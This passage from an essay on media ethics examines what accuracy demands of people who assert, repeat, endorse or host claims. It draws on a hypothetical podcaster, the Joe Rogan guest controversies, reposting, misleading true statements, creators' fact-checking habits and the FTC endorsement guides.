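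A duty can bind everyone and still require more of some people. All drivers must keep their brakes in order, but a coach company must inspect its brakes more often than someone who drives to church on Sundays. Clifford partly accepts this, since he says he condemned the shipowner because the belief mattered so much to others. Archer, Alfano and Dennis likewise think that people outside the public eye have the same duties as celebrities, but to a lesser degree. Lackey also holds that high-status people have a larger share of the duty to object.

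Even though Mara's duty is heavier, each of the 10,000 listeners who believe her still has some reason to look at the table before voting. If they all did, they would spend a total of 10,000 minutes, worth about $3,300, to find a mistake that Mara could have found in one minute.

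## What accuracy requires of those who repeat, endorse or host

Mara could have put her claim in front of a million listeners without making it herself, by reading out what a road-safety blogger had written or inviting him onto the podcast. People who pass on others' claims often say that the responsibility stays with whoever made them.

A speaker vouches for something when she tells her audience, or implies, that they can rely on it. What Mara vouches for and what she ought to check both depend on how she passes the claim on.

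| What Mara does | Example | What she vouches for | What she should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts | "Lower limits raised road deaths." | The claim is true | The evidence for it |
| Repeats | "A blogger says lower limits raised road deaths." | He said it, and it deserves attention | His words, and whether he has any basis for them |
| Endorses | "He's right," or "Trust him on roads." | The claim, or the man's reliability | The evidence, or his record |
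| Hosts | She interviews him for an hour | He is worth hearing on this subject | His record and his main claims, well enough to question him |
| Asks | "Could lower limits be killing people?" | The question is open | Whether somebody has already answered it |

Endorsing a person is riskier than endorsing a claim, because the endorsement also covers things that person hasn't said yet. Asking a question commits a speaker to the least. But if the statistics office has already published the answer, the question will wrongly suggest to listeners that nobody knows it.

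Someone who only repeats a claim may have more reason to check it than someone who makes her own. Attribution makes a claim less persuasive, but people also tend to know less about the claims they repeat. On the earlier figures, checking her own claim before the broadcast was worth $30,000 to other people. Suppose she attributes the claim to the blogger instead, and only a fifth as many listeners believe it. The expected cost of a false claim then falls from $1.5 million to $300,000. But if she knows nothing about the blogger, the chance of a mistake might be 20 percent instead of 2, which would make a check worth $60,000.

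### Reposts and reports

Marsili (2021), in *Retweeting*, argues that reposting a message on social media does not endorse it. He treats a repost as an unusual kind of quotation, which points to the original words instead of reproducing them. The Prindle Institute's *Retweets, Endorsements, and Indirect Speech Acts* supports the distinction with an example. If you post a promise to your partner to clean the house every day in August, and I repost it, I haven't promised to clean anything.

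Donald Trump has used this distinction as an excuse. Cardiff University's *Sharing bullshit on social media* reports that he reposted invented crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account. When an interviewer challenged him, he asked whether he was supposed to check every statistic and added, "All it was is a retweet."

Marsili's account does not support the excuse, because a person can be responsible for spreading a claim he never asserted. Frigerio (2023) compares people who repost to people who copy and distribute material. If someone photocopies a leaflet accusing a neighbour of theft and puts it through every door in the street, he has asserted nothing, but the neighbour has a serious complaint against him. He should have checked whether the charge had any basis before copying it.

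Reputation does little to enforce this duty. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili 2025) lists reposting among the features of online life that change people's incentives to be truthful, along with anonymous sources, information overload and the way platforms turn communication into a game. If people blame the original author when a reposted claim turns out to be false, the person who reposts it risks little by not checking it first.

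Journalists have made a similar defence. Cardiff University's *Responsibilities of the Media* (2020) discusses a lurid allegation about David Cameron, the former British prime minister, which dozens of newspapers repeated. The journalist who broke the story later admitted she had no evidence for it. She said she had "merely reported the account that the source gave us" and that readers could decide whether to believe it.

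The Cardiff essay replies that the relationship between journalists and readers is roughly like that between doctors and patients, because journalists know more and readers depend on them. The comparison overstates journalists' knowledge, since they are often not experts on what they report. But this journalist had spoken to the source and could ask how he knew. Her readers couldn't, so they were less able than she was to make the judgement she left to them.

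### The dispute over Joe Rogan

Joe Rogan, a comedian and martial arts commentator, hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts. On 10 April 2025 he brought together Douglas Murray, a British writer who supports Israel's war in Gaza, and Dave Smith, a comedian who opposes it. The episode drew more than 1.9 million YouTube views in about a day, according to Deseret News (2025).

Murray began by criticizing Rogan's choice of guests. One was Darryl Cooper, a podcaster who has called Winston Churchill the "chief villain" of the Second World War. Another was Ian Carroll, who has claimed that Israel carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Murray complained that listeners who hear only an unorthodox view will come to think it is the accepted one, though he didn't object to their hearing it. He also rejected the defence that such guests are just raising questions: "You're not asking questions.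 You're telling people something."

Murray accused some podcasters of pushing extreme opinions and then, when told they are wrong, saying that they are only comedians. When Rogan asked whether the solution was to avoid talking about these things, Murray said it was to have more experts around.

Sam Harris, a podcaster who considers Joe Rogan a good man, made the criticism more practical. In Mediaite's *Sam Harris Drops Brutal Takedown of Joe Rogan*, he says Rogan is out of his depth on important subjects, let Trump's falsehoods pass and even helped make them sound plausible. Harris allows that all the harm may be inadvertent, but he thinks Rogan could easily avoid it by getting his facts straight and paying two excellent journalists a million dollars a year each to sit beside him and check them.

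Rogan defended his choice of guests by telling Murray that he simply picks people he would like to talk to, as TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Podcast Guest Confronts Him for Platforming ‘Counter-Historical’ Views* reports. In the longer exchange in Mediaite's *Conservative Pundit Douglas Murray Clashes*, he said he invited Carroll to find out how someone gets into the conspiracy theory business, and denied that Cooper claims to be an expert. Smith asked what makes anyone an expert, and said it was reasonable for him to discuss wars in which his own government is involved. He added that officials had lost the public's trust by making claims about COVID-19 that later proved false.

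Mediaite's *Joe Rogan Hits at Douglas Murray* describes a later episode in which Rogan sharpened his argument. He said people with degrees are wrong all the time, and that Murray, whose degree is in English, isn't an expert either. He also named several pro-Israel guests he had hosted. His main complaint was that Murray had used "tactics rather than facts", so that they spent their time discussing who was entitled to speak instead of what was happening in Gaza.

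Rogan is right that a missing degree doesn't refute an argument. According to The Federalist (2025), Murray was so condescending that he undermined his own case. But if even experts are often wrong, a host who invites amateurs has more to check. Similarly, the officials' mistakes on COVID-19 that Smith points to are a good reason to check what officials say, but they don't make Cooper more reliable about Churchill.

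The defence that these are only conversations would work in a bar, where friends can interrupt and few people are listening. It also works for part of what Rogan does. If he invites Carroll to explain how he became a conspiracy theorist, Rogan vouches only that Carroll is an interesting case. But once Carroll starts saying who was behind the attacks, Rogan is giving that claim an audience, whatever his reason for inviting him.

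The critics' best argument may come from another podcaster, Konstantin Kisin, whom Lewis (2025) quotes. When Rogan covers martial arts, he invites champions and leading coaches. Smith has explained on the show why Russia invaded Ukraine, but Kisin could find no clip of him explaining jiu-jitsu moves, though Smith knows about as much about one subject as the other. Rogan evidently can find people who understand a subject, and does so when he cares about getting it right.

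Harris's proposal is also cheaper than it sounds. Lewis mentions a stretch of five shows in nine days. At that rate, Rogan would make about 200 a year, and the two journalists would cost about $10,000 an episode. If a false claim on his show did only as much expected harm as Mara's, preventing two such claims a year would justify the $2 million. Ordinary fact-checkers would charge much less than a million dollars each.

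Even professional fact-checkers disagree about Rogan. In Poynter's (2022) discussion of his COVID-19 episodes, Enock Nyariki, who had listened to him for more than 500 hours, called him curious, willing to admit mistakes and ready to challenge guests who seem illogical. Nyariki only wished that Rogan had also invited a mainstream expert. Nyariki's colleague Tom Jones replied that curiosity is not enough when bad information can kill people. A host needs to know enough to push back at once, because people who hear the first episode may never hear the correction in a later one.

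The complaints continued in July 2026, after Rogan's three-hour interview with Vice President JD Vance. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the interview a "safe space" and accused Rogan of being too chicken to interview him, according to Raw Story's *‘Chicken’ Joe Rogan gets Dem interview dare after 'cute' talk* (2026). Newsom is a political opponent who wanted the airtime, so his judgement of the interview deserves somewhat less weight.

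Rogan has moved towards part of his critics' view. *Joe Rogan Issues Warning to Trump After Midterm Losses* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that in November he rejected the idea of giving podcasters front-row seats at White House briefings and said the seats should go to real journalists. "We're not press people," he said, and he called it a sickness that society takes podcasters' opinions so seriously. He may be right about society, but he knows that people do take his opinions seriously, and what he owes them depends on how they will foreseeably react rather than on how they should.

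On 1 December, Joe Rogan said that he no longer wanted to discuss politics or interview politicians, apart from "a few good people". Cartwright (2026) notes in *Joe Rogan Makes U-Turn as He Vows to Step Back From Politics* that the show had just slipped from first to third in Apple's annual American rankings but was still first on Spotify's chart. Avoiding politics would prevent political errors on the show, but not medical ones.

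Rogan also endorsed Trump in 2024, which went well beyond hosting him. An endorser has the same reason as anyone else to take back what he said. Rogan partly did so in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, when he told the same audience on his show that some of what Trump stood for "turned out to not be real."

### How to interview someone who knows more

A host who follows Murray's remedy and invites more experts still has to decide how to handle them. In January 2024, the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* asked the immunologist Antonella Viola to say "once and for all" what intermittent fasting is. She answered that it works without major sacrifices and has no contraindications except for people with specific medical conditions. Other scientists, some at her own university, had already objected that a book she co-wrote on the subject played down the risks.

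One standard requires interviewers to check a guest's credentials. This would have kept some of Rogan's guests off the air, but it wouldn't have helped *Corriere*, since Viola is a professor who had published on the subject. Credentials are also hard for an outsider to judge. A distinguished cardiologist may know little about software that diagnoses heart disease, and a scientist whom colleagues have stopped trusting can become a celebrity among dissenters. Above all, real experts sometimes make mistakes or present a disputed view as settled.

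A stricter standard requires interviewers to contradict false or misleading claims on the spot, much as Lackey's duty to object would. This can work well. Poynter's fact-checkers admired an episode in which Josh Szeps, an Australian broadcaster, disputed Rogan's claims about vaccines and heart inflammation, and Rogan looked up a source during the recording. But Szeps had come prepared on that point. An interviewer who brings in a scientist to discuss fasting needs one because she can't judge every claim herself. If she does object, her audience has good reason to side with the guest she chose as the authority.

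The remaining standard is to ask questions that make experts show their evidence. Lani Watson and Notess distinguish two kinds. Expanding questions ask for detail, such as which medical conditions make fasting unwise. Contesting questions test a claim, for instance by asking the guest to respond to other specialists' finding that patients struggle to keep to the diet. Both kinds alert the audience that a claim may need qualifying, without setting the interviewer up as a rival expert. An interviewer can prepare them in an afternoon without a degree in the subject. In a good example from the same *Corriere* interview, the journalist told Viola that her view of alcohol had caused controversy and asked whether it was really so. She answered with a British study and a World Health Organization report.

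This is the best general standard for interviews with experts, but it is closer to contradiction than it seems. A question that challenges an expert usually contains a claim, such as that other specialists disagree, and the interviewer has to check that claim before asking. Questions also won't stop a guest who is determined to mislead. If a politician says that unemployment has doubled when it has fallen, the host should say that it has fallen, because official figures settle the matter and no special expertise is needed.

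It is useful for a host to combine the standards when a guest is an amateur. If Mara invites the blogger, she should look at his record first, ask him on air where his figures come from, and open the table while he talks. If he can't name a source, her listeners will learn something important about him. This also separates honest questions from the kind Murray complained about, because someone who really wants to know whether lower limits kill will wait for an answer and accept a good one.

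### True statements that mislead

The blogger might say nothing false. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* that news outlets, including very bad ones, rarely make up facts, and that they mislead by picking some true facts and ignoring others.

One of his examples concerns the 2020 American election. Fox News accurately reported that Senator Rand Paul had claimed there was statistical fraud. Paul was relying on a blog that had noticed a real, sudden jump in Joe Biden's votes in Wisconsin, which probably happened because Milwaukee reported all its absentee ballots at once. Everyone in the chain accurately repeated or described something, yet a reader of the Fox News report could easily conclude that somebody had stolen the election.

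A website accurately reported a poll in which 3.5 percent of people said COVID-19 had killed someone in their household and 7.9 percent said a vaccine had. But the United States has about 130 million households, so 7.9 percent would mean roughly 10 million vaccine deaths, about three times the country's deaths from all causes in an ordinary year. Alexander suspects that people misunderstood the question. The website could have spotted the problem by doing this arithmetic, which takes about a minute.

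Alexander stretches the argument too far with Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy site. It ran the headline "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook", about the school where a gunman murdered twenty children and six adults in 2012. An FBI table did list no murders for the town that year, because the state police had handled the case. But the FBI had not said that nobody died, so the headline was false. Jones also called the shooting a hoax, and a jury later awarded $965 million in damages for defamation, which requires a false statement. Alexander also concedes that another Infowars article contained a fake history of the Illuminati, though he notes that Infowars did not invent it.

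His broader point holds despite these cases, and it agrees with the earlier finding that unflagged headlines did more damage to vaccination than outright misinformation. He uses it to argue against censorship. If bad outlets simply made things up, a censor could remove falsehoods mechanically, but someone has to judge which true facts matter and which sources deserve trust, and censors can get that wrong or abuse the power to decide.

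The moral duty raises the same difficulty. A rule against false statements would permit the vaccine story, and nobody could keep a rule against ever misleading anyone, since somebody will misunderstand almost any sentence. A more usable test is whether the speaker would assert what a sensible listener will conclude. If an editor wouldn't print "vaccines have killed 10 million Americans" in his own name, he shouldn't print the poll without explaining why it is probably wrong.

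### Saying what one believes

Listeners also draw conclusions about what the speaker thinks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Kelsey Piper said publicly that she regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. More recently, the policy writer Dean Ball said on a podcast that fear of concentrated power had led him to defend open-source AI, but in public he had mostly argued that it helps innovation, because that made sense to people at the time. He also believes the innovation argument.

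Neither of them lied. The case against such reticence is that readers choose a writer to learn what she thinks, and naturally take her stated reasons to be her real ones. They can't allow for a belief they have never heard of. If everyone with an unusual but well-founded view waits for somebody braver to express it, the public may never hear it. This resembles Joshi's argument about the three engineers at the dam, though here the silence may come from professional caution as much as from fear.

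Ball reasonably replies that people need more confidence to recommend a policy for everyone than to make a personal decision. A journalist who stocks up on food because of a hunch shouldn't present the hunch as a finding. But she can say that officials consider the risk low, that she is more worried than they are, and that she can't fully defend her view. This takes one sentence and lets readers decide how much weight to give her view.

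The duty is less convincing when it covers motives as well as beliefs. Readers can assess whether Ball's argument about innovation is sound without knowing what first drew him to the subject. They lose more if he leaves out his strongest reason, because then nobody can examine it. So he mainly owes them the argument about power, not an account of his motives.

Sincerely believing a claim is no substitute for checking it. Mara believed what she said when she told a million people that lower limits kill. Rogan's admirers praise his authenticity, and he may well mean everything he says, but his sincerity is evidence only of what he thinks.

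### What creators say they do

In August and September 2024, researchers at Bowling Green State University surveyed 500 online creators in 45 countries for UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency. Dawn (2024) reports that 62 percent admitted not verifying information before sharing it. UNESCO's *2/3 of digital content creators do not check their facts before sharing* makes the milder claim that 62 percent do no "rigorous and systematic" fact-checking, so some of them may check occasionally.

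Some of what they post doesn't need checking either. According to Net Influencer, 58.1 percent draw on personal experience for their material, and someone describing her own holiday has little to verify. Only 38.7 percent use their own research and interviews with experts.

Their answers about how they judge a source are more troubling. About 42 percent look mainly at its likes and views, while 20.6 percent rely on what trusted friends or experts share and 19.4 percent consider the publisher's reputation. United Nations University adds that only 17 percent look for evidence and documentation. Popularity is a poor guide because views attract more views. If Mara trusts the blogger because he has many views, and her million listeners then watch him, the next host will see even more views and trust him for the same reason, though nobody has looked at the table.

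These creators described their own habits, and people tend to exaggerate their virtues, so the real figures may be worse. But 73 percent said they wanted training. Many of them may be careless because nobody has taught them to check. That would make them less blameworthy, but it wouldn't make their claims any safer to believe.

### When somebody pays

The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies the ban on deceptive advertising to creators and others who promote products. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and if she says she uses the product, she must have used it. She must clearly disclose any payment, gift or other connection to the seller that her audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust her. Anyone an advertisement presents as an expert must have the relevant expertise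 and have used it to assess the product. An endorser may be liable if she makes a claim that she knows, or should know, is deceptive.

The guides are not laws, so the agency still has to show that an endorsement broke the underlying ban. They also cover only commercial promotion. Suppose Mara takes money to recommend a dashboard camera. She has to disclose the payment, and if she claims without evidence that the camera prevents half of all crashes, she may be liable for that too. If she then tells the same listeners that lower speed limits kill, the guides don't apply, because she isn't selling anything. They would probably not apply even if a motorists' association had paid for the segment, since it promotes a position on a law and not a product.

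The gap is justified because a regulator can test a camera, but one that punished false claims about speed limits would be ruling on the question voters are about to decide, and the government that appoints its members may favor one side. Disclosure carries less of that risk, because an official can establish who paid Mara without deciding whether she is right. It also helps listeners less, because knowing about the payment doesn't tell them which year is in the left-hand column.

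Mara can hold herself to the stricter part of the rule on every subject, and ask what she should have known as well as what she knew.
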